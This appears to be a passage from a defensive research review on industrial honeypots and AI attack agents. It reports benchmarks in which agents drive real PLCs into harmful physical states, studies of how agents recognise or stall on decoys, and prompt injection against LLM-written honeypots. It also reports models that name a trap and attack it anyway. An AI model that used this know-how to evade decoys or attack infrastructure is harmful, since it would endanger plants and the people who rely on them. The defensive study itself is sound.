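Perine (2020), a member of the team, concluded in the talk *Faking A Factory* that attackers seemed to care more about using a clean internet address than about disrupting production. Perine also warned that a high-interaction honeypot needs daily attention, because it will collapse if its operators don't deal with incidents as they happen. The factory's realism also made work for outsiders. A security researcher, Dan Tentler, reported it to the authorities, including the US government's emergency response team for industrial systems, before Trend Micro got in touch.

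Forescout (2025), another security company, recorded something closer to an attack on infrastructure. In September 2025, the pro-Russian hacktivist group TwoNet logged in to the HMI of Forescout's decoy water treatment plant with the default password. Over about 27 hours, the group defaced the login page, disconnected the PLCs from the HMI, changed the PLCs' setpoints (the values a controller is set to maintain), and turned off logs and alarms. It then claimed on Telegram to have attacked a real plant. It never tried to take over the computer running the HMI.

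Dale Peterson's *Water Treatment Honeynet Incident Analysis* (2025) calls the decoy that TwoNet broke into "a very soft target" because its HMI was apparently open to the internet with a default password. Peterson also points out that the attribution to TwoNet relies on claims in a chat, though these indicate that the group hadn't realised it was attacking a honeypot.

Other visitors to Forescout's honeypots targeted the controllers directly. One switched a PLC to stop mode. In February 2025, someone used four Iranian IP addresses to scan PLCs and write values to them over several days. In March, a visitor spent more than four hours changing settings on the HMI but did not follow up with a serious attack. Forescout thinks the visitor may have recognised the honeypot or lacked the skill or motivation to go further.

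| Deployment | Time online | Physical process | Most serious action against the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoneyPLC | 5 months | None | Four stop commands |
| Trend Micro's factory | Nearly 8 months | Readings generated by the PLCs' own programs | Starting and stopping production from the HMI |
| ICSLure | 30 days | Simulated turbine with live wind data | None, only scans |
| Forescout's honeypots | Not stated | Not described in detail | Changing setpoints, disabling alarms, stopping a PLC |

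ICSLure had the most realistic process and recorded the least. But it was also online for the shortest time and had an address that may have looked suspicious, so this doesn't show that process realism is useless. Still, easy access and a screen to play with seem to have done more to attract human visitors than a convincing plant did. Hilt and colleagues invented a whole company for sophisticated attackers, who may never have come, or may have looked at it and left without doing anything recognisable.

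None of these deployments reported an AI agent among its visitors. That is unsurprising, since all the records are older than ARTEX, and it doesn't rule out sightings on other industrial honeypots. An operator might also have missed one. Forescout judged the Iranian activity probably manual because the visitor paused between actions, switched tools and addresses, and varied the settings. An AI agent that reads each result before choosing its next step could behave similarly.

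### How many exposed industrial devices are decoys

An attacker who searches the internet for industrial equipment will find many honeypots. In *All that Glitters is not Gold*, Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis (2025) used scanning data to identify about 150,000 addresses in 175 countries that responded in one of 17 industrial protocols. They estimate that around 15% of these were honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. The share reached 92% for one protocol, and they attribute such high shares largely to advanced honeypots that imitate many protocols at once.

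These are estimates, because nobody has a complete list of honeypots to check them against. Mladenov and colleagues combined several kinds of indirect evidence and sorted the suspected honeypots into three levels of confidence. About two-thirds fell in the upper two. This method presumably finds crude honeypots more easily than good ones, and it may count some oddly configured real devices as fake. Still, honeypots are probably much more common than some earlier work suggested. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Shodan's detector and found only 1,174 honeypots alongside 100,766 industrial devices.

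Given these numbers, many simple decoys are a good choice for a defender who wants an early warning. If an attacker picked ten of the 150,000 addresses at random, the chance of hitting at least one honeypot would be about 80% at the lower estimate and 94% at the higher one. This would hold even if the honeypots could only log connections. But an attacker who knows the odds has good reason to check what a device is before doing anything revealing.

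### What agents did with real controllers

*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI agents get once they can reach a controller. It connected four commercial PLCs, from Siemens, Schneider, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi, to simulations of four industrial processes, such as a water tank and a heating system. The agents knew the controller's network address, the process it controlled, and the harmful physical state they had to bring about, but not which protocol the controller used or which of its stored values affected the process. They also had a tool that reported the state of the process, a little like an operator's display.

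Five models each made three attempts at every combination of PLC and process, for a total of 240. Each attempt had a limit of 100 actions and one hour. To succeed, an agent had to keep the process in the harmful state for 30 seconds.

| Furthest point reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Stopped before getting a valid reading from the PLC | 98 |
| Got a reading but changed nothing that affected the process | 5 |
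| Changed a value linked to the process, but without the required lasting effect | 62 |
| Met the objective | 75 |

The agents mostly failed either at the beginning or near the end. Almost every agent that could read from a PLC also managed to change a value that mattered, but 62 of those 137 attempts didn't produce the required result. In 40 of the 62, the agent disturbed the process for at least five seconds but didn't maintain the full objective for 30 seconds. The control program often counteracted the agent's changes, and some objectives required the agent to keep two quantities within limits at once.

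The early failures depended heavily on the controller. All 60 attempts on the Siemens PLC and 58 of 60 on the Schneider produced a valid reading, compared with 12 of 60 on each of the others. With the Beckhoff, every agent found the right service, but most never got it to return data. Zhou and colleagues used only one PLC for each protocol, so they can't tell whether the protocol or something else about the device caused the failures.

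The model mattered just as much. GPT 5.5 met the objective in 38 of its 48 attempts, while the other four succeeded between 5 and 15 times each. An average over all five is therefore a poor predictor of what a particular agent would do, and newer models would probably do better.

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues gave the agents richer process readings, including intermediate physical quantities, the state of the control loop and summaries of recent changes. This experiment used only the Siemens and Schneider PLCs and three of the four processes. It compared 90 attempts with the richer readings to 90 matching attempts without them. The agents managed to read from the PLCs and change relevant values in about as many attempts with the richer readings as without them. But of the attempts in which they changed a relevant value, 64.0% succeeded with the richer readings (57 of 89) and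 44.2% without them (38 of 86).

### Which layers would an agent test?

PLCBench tested no honeypots, and nobody asked the agents to consider whether the equipment was genuine. Anything it suggests about decoys is therefore inference.

An agent can't use a controller without valid protocol replies, so any attempt to use a decoy tests its replies. But 98 attempts failed to get a reading from real, working PLCs, so an agent that gives up early hasn't necessarily recognised the decoy. The choice of device could matter more than the quality of the imitation. A perfect copy of the Beckhoff PLC would have revealed little about what most of these agents wanted to do to the process, because most would never have got that far. A Siemens or Schneider decoy would have been better for learning this.

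Agents may also not need real hardware. Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a PLC that existed only in software and used Modbus for all four processes. All 60 attempts changed a relevant value, and 30 met the objective. Once they had changed such a value, agents succeeded about as often on the software PLC (50.0%) as on the physical ones (54.7%). If this carries over to honeypots, a defender could leave out ICSLure's physical PLC and spend the money on the process instead. The comparison doesn't cover agents that are actively looking for signs of a fake, and real hardware might still help there.

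An agent with a physical objective would have good reason to test the process, since it can only tell from the readings whether it is succeeding. HoneyPLC would give such an agent no response, so the operator would see its first attempt at manipulation but might learn little about its plan. If the process responded, the agent would have to reveal how it corrects its mistakes and what state it is trying to reach. The experiment with richer readings suggests that more detail would let more agents get that far. The readings would also have to agree with one another, so each extra one makes the simulation harder to build.

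Many agents in PLCBench changed a relevant value on a genuine controller and still failed, partly because the control program counteracted their changes. A decoy tank that fills or empties exactly as instructed might therefore be less realistic than one whose controller acts to restore the normal level. It would also be less informative, because the agent would succeed at once and have no need to try anything else.

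It is much less certain that an agent would leave if the process didn't respond. In PLCBench, most agents that got stuck carried on until they ran out of actions or time. For example, 40 of the 48 attempts that found the Beckhoff's service but got no data from it used all 100 actions. A defender who only wants to waste an agent's time might manage with a fairly poor simulation.

There are two reasons to be cautious about these findings. Zhou and colleagues told the agents to check how the process responded to their changes and discouraged them from giving up early, so both habits may be weaker in agents with other instructions. The richer readings also came from the benchmark's own status tool. An agent attacking a honeypot would have to get them from the controller or an HMI, and it might trust them less.

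PLCBench also left out the surrounding network and started the agents with direct access to a single controller. A real attack agent would often have to get through that network first. ARTEX's known methods target ordinary corporate systems, so an agent of that kind would probably reach a honeypot's workstation or HMI long before its PLC. Many agents would also have no physical objective. An agent looking for passwords or customer data could search the whole of Trend Micro's factory without ever reading a sensor, so the effort of simulating the physical process would be wasted on it.

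## Do AI agents notice that a honeypot is fake?

An agent that recognises a honeypot could leave before doing anything worth recording. Several groups have tested whether AI models and agents recognise decoys, though mostly not on industrial equipment.

### Recognition without special knowledge

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, ran the experiment most directly relevant to industrial honeypots. They built an attack agent, also called Rouxii, in which a language model decides which of a fixed set of programs to run against a target. The programs always work the same way, so only the model's decisions vary. The model reads the programs' output and labels each service as a honeypot, real or absent.

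The target was a computer running various combinations of the honeypots Cowrie, Conpot and GasPot. Conpot offered a web page and two industrial protocols, Modbus and Siemens's S7. In some of the eleven network layouts, a real SSH server replaced Cowrie. The researchers used three open models of 27 to 32 billion parameters, small enough to run on their own hardware, and repeated the whole set of layouts twelve times. These runs and those of two existing attack agents, PentestGPT and HackingBuddy, produced 1,544 reports.

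Rouxii agents with no special knowledge of honeypots identified 189 of the 1,008 decoys they met, or 19%. They took nearly all the others for real services. On Conpot and GasPot, the two industrial honeypots, they identified only 11%. Both averages conceal large differences between services and between models:

| Imitated service | Gemma 4 | Qwen 3.6 | DeepSeek-R1 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
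| SSH server (Cowrie) | 100% | 42% | 63% | 98 of 144 (68%) |
| Controller's web page (Conpot) | 0% | 33% | 81% | 82 of 216 (38%) |
| Tank gauge (GasPot) | 0% | 7% | 0% | 5 of 216 (2%) |
| S7 (Conpot) | 0% | 6% | 0% | 4 of 216 (2%) |
| Modbus (Conpot) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 of 216 (0%) |

The 11% detection rate for industrial honeypots overstates how well agents recognize industrial decoys, because it includes Conpot's web page, which accounts for 82 of the 91 correct answers and uses the same technology as any other website. In the three industrial protocols, agents identified 9 of 648 decoys, or 1.4%. Gemma 4 was the most extreme case. It identified every SSH decoy and never mistook the real SSH server for one, but it missed all 288 other decoys.

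Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the gap to training data, which contains far more material on SSH and the web than on industrial protocols. This is plausible, but the experiment had only one honeypot for each service, so part of the gap could be due to Cowrie being easier to recognise than Conpot or GasPot.

Cordeiro and colleagues mainly argue that the agents had the evidence but didn't interpret it as deception. An automatic check found at least one known sign of a honeypot in the output for 853 of the 857 industrial decoys that these agents had judged to be either real or fake. When the researchers told the same models what to look for, the models identified 97% of all the honeypots. The researchers conclude that the limit is "framing, not evidence". "Knowledge" might be a better word than "framing", because the added instructions explained what the signs meant, and the signs are of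 little use to an agent that can't interpret them. The 19% is weak reassurance for defenders, since an attacker could change it by adding to the agent's instructions.

The 19% may also be too high for agents in real attacks. Even the agents without special knowledge had to choose between three labels, one of which was "honeypot", so the task raised the possibility of a decoy. A criminal who sends an agent to steal passwords might never mention decoys.

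PentestGPT identified 11% of the same 1,008 decoys, and HackingBuddy, which works only over SSH, identified 16% of 198. These scores are only slightly worse than Rouxii's, but unlike Rouxii, neither agent could tell SSH decoys from real SSH servers. PentestGPT called 8 of 144 SSH decoys honeypots, and also 19 of 144 real servers. HackingBuddy called 31 of 198 decoys honeypots, and 35 of 198 real servers. Rouxii called 98 of 144 decoys honeypots, but only 7 of 144 real servers.

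All three agents used the same models, so the harness must have made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1 flagged 63% of the SSH decoys and 4% of the real servers in Rouxii, but 36% of the decoys and 39% of the real servers in HackingBuddy. The recognition rate therefore depends on the combination of model, harness and instructions, and a defender can't infer it from the model's name alone.

### Stalling

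PentestGPT produced no valid verdict on 626 of the 1,008 decoys (62%). In 511 of these cases it never reached a verdict, and in the other 115 it reported a finding about a service it had never properly contacted. Forty of its runs were so unproductive that they ended without a report.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this stalling, and trace most of it to a mismatch between the agent's tools and the industrial protocols. It goes roughly like this:

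1. The agent finds an open port and connects to it with a general-purpose network tool, which might well get an answer from an ordinary server.
2. The honeypot accepts the connection and waits for a request in its own industrial protocol.
3. The tool can't speak that protocol, so no valid request arrives and the honeypot sends nothing useful back.
4. The agent tries again, often in much the same way, until it gives up, runs out of time or makes up an answer.

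PentestGPT often stalled on decoys for the three industrial protocols, reaching a verdict on only 27% to 29% of them. Rouxii, which had programs for each protocol, reached one on every decoy. PentestGPT's runs with DeepSeek-R1 averaged nearly two and a half hours, whereas Rouxii without special knowledge took about five minutes across the three models.

A stalled agent hasn't concluded that anything is wrong, so it hasn't recognised the honeypot, but it also hasn't received anything that could convince it the honeypot is real. Cordeiro and colleagues count stalls as a success for the honeypots, which seems too generous because a genuine controller would probably have stopped the same tools in the same way. Many of the agents in PLCBench, where nobody was trying to deceive them, also failed to get a reading.

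When an agent stalls, the honeypot can log only when the agent connected, how often it came back and what unusable text it sent. This is enough for an alarm, and the stall may waste a lot of the attacker's time. But because the agent never made a valid request, researchers learn almost nothing about what it would do to a pump, such as which values it would read or change. Session length is also a poor measure of how convincing a decoy is, since the longest sessions may come from agents that are stuck.

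PentestGPT identified roughly two in five of the industrial decoys it judged as honeypots, far more than Rouxii did without special knowledge. This may not reflect any skill, because an agent that can't get a sensible reply might suspect a decoy for that reason alone, and would then suspect a real controller too.

### False alarms and old emulators

Cordeiro and colleagues report that agents told what to look for mistook only 1 of the 142 real services they judged (0.7%) for a honeypot. But every one of those services was the same SSH server. The experiment included no real industrial equipment, so it doesn't show how often the same agents would mistake a genuine PLC for a honeypot.

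The missing false-alarm rate matters because many exposed industrial devices are decoys, 15% to 25% according to Mladenov and colleagues. If an agent examined 1,000 devices and recognised all 200 honeypots among them, a false-alarm rate of 0.7% would make it avoid about six of the other 800, which are real controllers. At 19%, PentestGPT's rate on the real SSH servers it judged, the agent would avoid about 150. That would benefit the owners of those 150 devices and leave the attacker with a much less useful list of targets.

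Real controllers can behave oddly because they are often old and their manufacturers may have implemented only part of a protocol. An agent that treats every oddity as a sign of deception could easily do worse on them than on a standard SSH server.

The decoys were also a narrow sample. Conpot and GasPot are well-known emulators whose weaknesses researchers have documented for years, and neither simulates a physical process in any depth. The experiment didn't include anything like HoneyPLC or ICSLure, or any honeypots that use a language model to write their replies, which *Honeyval* (2026) evaluates separately. If agents without special knowledge fail to recognize 98.6% of crude industrial decoys, better decoys can hardly improve on that, though they might make more difference against an agent that knows what to look for.

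The results for these models and decoys were stable across the twelve repetitions. Agents without special knowledge identified at most 23.8% of the decoys in any repetition. But repeating the same layouts can't show how a different honeypot or a more capable model would do, and all three models were far smaller than the best ones available in 2026.

### Naming a trap and attacking it anyway

Recognizing a honeypot helps an attacker only if the attacker then acts differently. *Hacking the Hackers* (Prinos, Brush and Denton, 2026), a white paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, reports that models frequently identify a trap and attack it anyway, which it calls the recognition–action gap.

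The Honeyquest questionnaire, which Kahlhofer and colleagues had used with people, was later given to 21 models from ten providers. The models ranged from one with 8 billion parameters to frontier models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and they made 10,962 decisions in total.

The models attacked the trap in 78.5% of cases, compared with 37% for people. When a model's written reasoning mentioned that something might be a trap, the model still attacked it 73.4% of the time and correctly avoided it only 20%. Claude Opus 4.8 named a trap in its reasoning far more often than Llama 4 Maverick (98% versus 10%) but attacked slightly more of the traps (73% versus 68%).

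Not all of these numbers show that models knowingly attack traps. The models also marked 77.6% of the real weaknesses, against 44% for people. A respondent who marks almost everything that looks interesting would mark many traps and many real weaknesses without being especially drawn to traps. People attacked lines in the ordinary texts in 44% of their answers. The same figure for the models would be the best check, but the white paper doesn't give it.

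Some of the published examples don't clearly support the headline finding. Claude Opus 4.8 attacks a trap it has not recognised, after writing that nothing in the text looks like deliberate bait. Kimi K2.5 correctly identifies two lines as decoys and leaves them alone, but attacks a third line that is also a trap. Two other examples do fit the finding. An unnamed model calls a file named passwords.txt "an obvious honeypot", Claude Opus 4.7 calls a line "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing", and both attack anyway. If the 73.4% includes many cases like Kimi's, the true gap is smaller.

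Opus 4.7's choice might be sensible. Marking a trap in a questionnaire carries no penalty, so a line with a modest chance of being a real weakness is worth marking. In a real network, an intruder could set off an alarm by taking the bait. But the human participants faced no penalty either and took the bait half as often, so the lack of a penalty doesn't explain the whole difference.

Prinos and colleagues also argue that more capable models are no better at resisting traps. As evidence, they report almost no correlation (0.08) between how often models named traps and how often they attacked them. This figure appears to compare the 21 models with one another, so it can't show whether a given model is more careful with the lines it suspects than with others. The results for successive versions suggest that resistance may be improving. Claude Opus attacked 92% of traps in version 4.6, 77% in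 4.7 and 73% in 4.8, and GPT fell from 82% in version 5.4 to 72% in 5.5. Kimi is a counterexample, with 61% for K2 Thinking and 92% for K2.5. All 21 models attacked traps far more often than the average person did. The white paper goes further and compares them with "the best human attackers", but it gives no separate figure for them.

Traps had drawn people away from real weaknesses, but Prinos and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of this kind on the models. This matters for defenders who hope to use decoys as a distraction. Prinos and colleagues suggest that an agent can pursue the bait and the real target together. However, the questionnaire makes this especially easy because marking a second line takes no extra time.

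The security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) lists several more limits in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*. Each model answered in a single turn, with one fixed prompt and no tools or memory, and the texts covered only the reconnaissance stage of an attack. This setup leaves out an attack agent's ability to test a suspicious item, read the result and revise its judgment. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) makes the related point that an agent with evidence of deception can reconsider whether a machine is worth more of its budget.

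### Frontier models in live attacks

*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) looks for the same gap in actual attacks on web applications. The researchers planted decoys in the applications and told the attacking agent, ARTEX running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, to be sceptical of any shortcut that looked too convenient. In 110 valid runs, only 10 of its final reports described any item as a decoy or trap, and 5 of those 10 still presented some planted value as genuine. In one run, ARTEX identified an administrator password as a decoy and then reported a secret key from the same file as real.

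This resembles the questionnaire result, though ten reports is a small sample. The reports also don't show the order of ARTEX's findings, so it isn't clear whether ARTEX had already recognised one decoy when it accepted another as real.

Claude Opus 4.8 did much better in the same study. It never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs, although it had marked 73% of the traps for attack in the questionnaire. These results are compatible because marking a line is only a proposal to investigate it, whereas a submitted secret is a final answer that the agent has had time to check. The researchers had also given Opus examples of suspicious items and asked it to note any decoys, so it was forewarned. ARTEX and Opus differed in model, harness and instructions, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

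A decoy may work as an alarm even if the agent eventually concludes that it is fake. Brucato (2026), in *Webinar*, summarises an experiment by Tracebit, a company that sells canary credentials and similar decoys. Ten frontier models attacked a test environment on Amazon's cloud service in 951 runs. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the environment, the model touched a canary before the attack succeeded, and the typical warning came eight minutes before the first critical action. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a later test in which ARTEX touched a canary in all 59 runs, mostly within five minutes. These figures don't show whether the agents thought the decoys were real, since an agent could set off a canary while checking whether it is one.

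Tracebit has a commercial interest in these results, but its *deception vs autonomous ai attackers* openly calls offensive AI agents an "existential threat" to the company, partly because AI can process enough data to pick out decoys that don't fit their surroundings. Tracebit's later work gives this worry some support. In its *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), seven models attacked a cloud environment containing up to nine kinds of deception. With all nine in place, four of the models reached none of their objectives in 40 runs. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Claude Opus and 2 of 10 for GLM. Tracebit concludes that more capable models are harder to deceive. With only about ten runs per model, the difference between Opus and GLM means little, but Astra's lead is large.

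None of these tests of frontier models measured whether they could recognize an industrial honeypot. It is reasonable to expect the best models to beat the 1.4% that the small models managed on industrial protocols, if only because they probably know more about those protocols.

### Warned people and warned agents

In the pilot for the Tularosa study, people became slower when researchers told them to expect decoys. The vaguer warning in the main study had less effect on its own. AI agents also respond to warnings. In Tracebit's test of ten models, agents warned about possible deception were significantly less likely to reach the worst outcomes (Cox 2026, *Context bombs*). According to hrbrmstr, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the models whose success rate fell sharply.

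This is hard to reconcile with the recognition–action gap. Opus 4.7 attacked 77% of the traps in the questionnaire, sometimes after it had itself mentioned the risk, yet a short warning changed its behaviour in a live attack. Prinos and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and think it needs further research. A warning in the instructions may affect the model more than a doubt it mentions in passing. The difference may also arise because a live agent can check more carefully or stop, which the questionnaire didn't allow.

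Rouxii allows a more controlled comparison. Cordeiro and colleagues showed each agent its own scan report and asked for its next step, then asked again with the same report and a warning that honeypots were present. Agents without special knowledge had first proposed an attack in 795 cases, and after the warning they switched to avoiding the target in 23% of them. Agents that knew what to look for switched in 40% of 584 cases. The warning had more effect on agents that could use it, but neither group switched in most cases. These totals include real services as well as honeypots, so some of the caution was misplaced.

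A real system can be safer if an attacking agent mistakes it for a decoy. In one of its October tests, Tracebit planted a false security report that described real targets as canaries. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some accepted the report and stopped early, leaving targets they could have exploited. These agents acted on a belief about deception, but they got it from the report, not from inspecting the targets.

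Cox points out that defenders don't write an attacker's prompts, so they can't add a warning there. The false report shows that they may be able to put one where the agent will read it. This suits a defender who wants agents to leave a real waterworks alone, but it could backfire on a honeypot, since an agent that believes the warning may leave before it reveals what it came to do.

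## Can a language model play the part of the fake system?

Since late 2022, researchers have experimented with having a language model write a honeypot's replies, because it can answer requests that the programmers of decoys like Cowrie and Conpot didn't foresee. They hope to give intruders as much to do as a real computer would, without giving them one to misuse, since the model only produces text.

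### How it works

Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, surveyed this research (the title is short for "systematization of knowledge") and found that the designs were converging on the same parts. Suppose an intruder logs in to a fake Linux server, creates a file and then asks for a list of files. A full version of the design would handle each command like this:

1. An ordinary program accepts the command and passes it to a filter.
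2. The filter sends simple commands, and anything that looks like a scanning script, to a fixed responder much like a conventional honeypot. Only the rest goes to the model.
3. The honeypot assembles a prompt from a description of the imitated computer, a record of what the intruder has changed so far, the earlier commands that still matter, and the new command.
4. The model writes what a real computer would have displayed, and the honeypot sends it to the intruder.
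5. The honeypot logs the exchange and updates its record of changes.

The stored record is necessary because the model retains nothing between calls. If the prompt doesn't mention the new file, the model will probably leave it out of the list.

Designs differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. The first working system sent every command to GPT-3.5 along with the full history. *LLMHoney* (Malhotra, 2025) kept a fake file system in ordinary storage, answered common commands from it, and used a model only for new ones. Other groups trained small models on examples of a single protocol. Most of these honeypots imitate a Linux command line, and a few imitate databases, web services or mail servers.

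### What goes wrong

A language model playing the fake system may contradict itself. In one study that Bridges and colleagues review, five graduate students judged more than 1,400 of GPT-3.5's replies and found only 52% convincing. Newer models do better on single replies, but in a long session any model has more earlier statements it could contradict.

Long sessions also make the honeypot slower and more expensive. If it sends the whole history with every request, the model reads one exchange for the first request, two for the second, and so on. That adds up to 820 exchanges over 40 requests and 3,240 over 80, so doubling the session roughly quadruples the reading. Trimming the history saves money, but it can remove details the model needs to avoid contradicting itself.

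Another weakness is that the intruder's text becomes part of the prompt, so it can include instructions to the model (prompt injection). If the model follows them, it may drop its role. This does less harm than taking over a real server, because the model controls nothing, but it ruins the decoy. Some designs check incoming text for such instructions and use a separate model call to check the replies. An intruder can also flood the honeypot with requests, each of which costs the defender money. One group found that ordinary internet traffic alone exceeded the limits that model providers set.

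A language model can output a message that a download has finished, but no file has been downloaded. Bridges and colleagues think this sort of limitation will always let a skilled person tell that a purely simulated system is fake.

### What the early evaluations left out

Bridges and colleagues sort the evaluations by what they measure: whether replies seem believable, whether they match a real system's, what the attacker spends and reveals, and what the honeypot costs. The last two determine whether a honeypot is worth running, but many studies only compared replies with a real system's or asked a few people for their opinion.

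Putting the honeypot on the internet didn't help much, because simple scanning scripts produced 99.2% of the activity in a three-week deployment. In the remaining sessions, the best model-written honeypot received an average of 5.83 commands and Cowrie received 2.96. That is nearly double but only about three more commands, and nobody can tell whether a session ended because the attacker recognised the honeypot or because the script had finished.

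Bridges and colleagues argue that the right target for model-written honeypots is an AI agent, rather than scripts, which don't need them, or skilled people, who will see through them. This was mostly conjecture in 2025, since very few of the studies had used an agent.

### Honeyval

*Honeyval*, a study by Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, tested language models as honeypots imitating 16 small web applications, such as a shopping cart, a wiki and a login service. The model received a formal description of the application and wrote every reply. The researchers tried five inexpensive models and, for comparison, built a simple rule-based honeypot for each application.

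Four agents attacked the honeypots. Two used a basic harness the team wrote, one with Gemini 3 Flash and the other with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The other two were commercial coding agents, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, running on the same two models. Each agent had a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, that was impossible to achieve on the honeypots. On real versions of the applications with a deliberate flaw, the agents succeeded between 59% and 99% of the time, so they were reasonably competent attackers.

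The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the model-written honeypots, about 2.6 times the 30.7 they sent to the rule-based ones. The gain depended heavily on the agent. The basic agent with Gemini 3 Flash sent nearly six times as many requests to the model-written honeypots, while Gemini CLI sent only 1.7 times as many.

The researchers had told the agents that the application might be a honeypot, and to report it and leave if it was. The agents recognised the rule-based honeypots at what Vero and colleagues call "an overwhelming rate", and the model-written ones in 24% of runs. For the model-written honeypots, the rates were 11% for the basic agent with Sonnet, 15% for Claude Code, 22% for the basic agent with Gemini, and 49% for Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI's higher rate doesn't show much skill at telling fake applications from real ones, because in a separate experiment with one of the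 honeypots it flagged 33% of the fake applications and 26% of the real ones.

| Model writing the replies | Median delay | Functional tests passed | Requests per run | Runs in which agents recognised it | Attacker's cost ÷ honeypot's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.3 s | 97.5% | 70.4 | 16% | 2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.7 s | 91.3% | 71.7 | 30% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.7 s | 85.0% | 77.7 | 21% | 2.0 |
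| Qwen 3.5 9B | 9.6 s | 76.2% | 81.7 | 33% | 3.4 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 4.3 s | 71.2% | 90.9 | 21% | 8.9 |

The functional tests check whether the honeypot answers harmless requests as the real application would. Vero and colleagues see no clear link between delay and recognition, but in these averages the two slowest models were also the two that agents recognised most often. In their logs, the agents repeatedly cite slow replies as evidence, so delay probably matters somewhat.

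Making the honeypot faster or cheaper also made Gemini CLI more likely to recognize it. With DiffusionGemma, a model the team ran on its own hardware, reusing stored replies cut the delay from 0.6 to 0.2 seconds, but Gemini CLI's recognition rate rose from 50% to 79%. When a smaller model selected which requests needed the session history, the Gemini 3 Flash honeypot passed 61% of the functional tests instead of 97%, and recognition rose from 38% to 66%. Gemini CLI's judgments are unreliable, but both results fit the idea that agents notice contradictions.

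Using a model doesn't guarantee a good decoy. Gemini CLI recognised Trapster, an existing honeypot program, in 97% of runs when Trapster used fixed rules and in 99% when a model wrote the replies. Trapster gives its model only the address from the visitor's request, so even a good model would struggle to reply convincingly.

### A cost example

The last column of the table shows what the attacker paid to run its model divided by what the defender paid. The ratio averaged 3.5 across all 20 combinations of agent and honeypot model, but a few very high values account for much of that. The median was about 2.2, and in four combinations the defender paid more than the attacker.

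Runs in the study often cost less than a dollar, so suppose that 1,000 attacks cost the attacker 50 cents each, or $500 in total. The highest ratio of attacker cost to defender cost was 14.8, for Claude Code attacking a GPT 5.4 Nano honeypot, which would cost the defender about $34. The lowest was 0.28, for the basic Gemini agent attacking a Claude Haiku 4.5 honeypot, which would cost the defender about $1,786. Switching that honeypot to GPT 5.4 Nano would raise the ratio to 1.4 and cut the defender's bill to about $357.

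These ratios apply only to attackers who pay for a model. A scanning script costs its owner almost nothing to run, so a defender who let a model answer every script would pay nearly all of the cost. On the open internet, a good filter that keeps scripts away from the model could easily save more money than a cheaper model.

### When the readings must obey physics

Honeyval tested only web applications. Industrial protocols are harder for a model to imitate because many use binary packets, in which one wrong byte can invalidate the whole message, and the numbers in those packets have to describe a physical process.

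*LLMPot* (Vasilatos, Mahboobeh and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to imitate both industrial protocols and the physical processes behind them. *A Hybrid Honeypot for Cyber Detection and Deception in Industrial Control Systems* (Russo, Marasco and Colajanni, 2026) accepts that the model can imitate Modbus and S7, but objects that it makes up values without real process data and doesn't check them against physical limits.

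Russo and colleagues used a language model only to write their honeypot's sensor readings. They first asked five language models, two of them specialised in code, to write packet headers for EtherNet/IP, another industrial protocol, and the best models got two out of six right. Worked examples helped a lot, and one model then got three out of three, but a honeypot needs every packet to be valid, so they left the packets to ordinary code. The model receives the state of a water treatment plant, taken from an 11-day recording, and a checking program corrects any reading that breaks certain rules, such as one that shows water flowing while the pump is off.

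EtherNet/IP identifies sensors by readable names, and a visitor can ask for a name that the recording doesn't contain. The model can then make up a plausible answer, which a fixed table can't do.

In a five-minute test with 832 requests, 99.2% of the readings satisfied four simple rules before correction, and replies took 56.8 milliseconds on average. That is fast enough for most industrial equipment, and far faster than any of the five main models in Honeyval. But the test checked the readings only against those four rules, and no attacker took part.

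A series of readings can pass simple checks on range and rate of change and still be physically impossible. Suppose a tank has a base of 10 square metres and receives 2 cubic metres an hour more than it loses. The level must rise 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 metres an hour. If it starts at 1.50 metres, readings every quarter of an hour should be 1.55, 1.60, 1.65 and 1.70. A language model might instead write 1.53, 1.58, 1.56 and 1.61. These would pass both checks, but the level drops once while the tank is filling and ends 9 centimetres too low.

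Russo and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their system doesn't model the physical process, so it doesn't capture slow drifts or the way a controller and its sensors affect each other over several minutes. Sahu, Paul and Macwan (2026), in *Network- and Device-Level Cyber Deception for Contested Environments Using RL and LLMs*, make a similar point about DNP3, a protocol common in power grids. A fake substation device has to reply at the right speed, agree with what the control centre already knows, and check commands as a real device would. Sahu and colleagues therefore also constrain and check their model's output.

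Plausible text is therefore probably enough for a visitor who only asks what a device is or reads a value once, but not for an agent like those in PLCBench, which changed a value and watched the process respond. For such agents, a conventional simulator should calculate the numbers, as one does for the turbine that Pironti and colleagues attached to a real PLC. The language model could still write the rest, such as web pages, file contents and maintenance notes.

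### What a longer interaction proves

A longer session gives the defender more to record, but it doesn't prove that the decoy was convincing, as the stalled agents in the Rouxii experiment showed. Across the five models in Honeyval, the fewer functional tests a model passed on average, the more requests it received. The least accurate model, GPT 5.4 Nano, kept agents the longest. With only five models, this could be a coincidence, or faulty replies may have given the agents more to retry. In that case, some of the extra log entries would reflect only the agents' confusion.

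The researchers also told the honeypots to assure suspected attackers that the application was secure. Interactions lengthened from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but the recognition rate also rose from 24% to 45%. Telling the honeypots to try prompt injection on suspected AI agents did worse on both measures, with 49.1 requests and a recognition rate of 50%.

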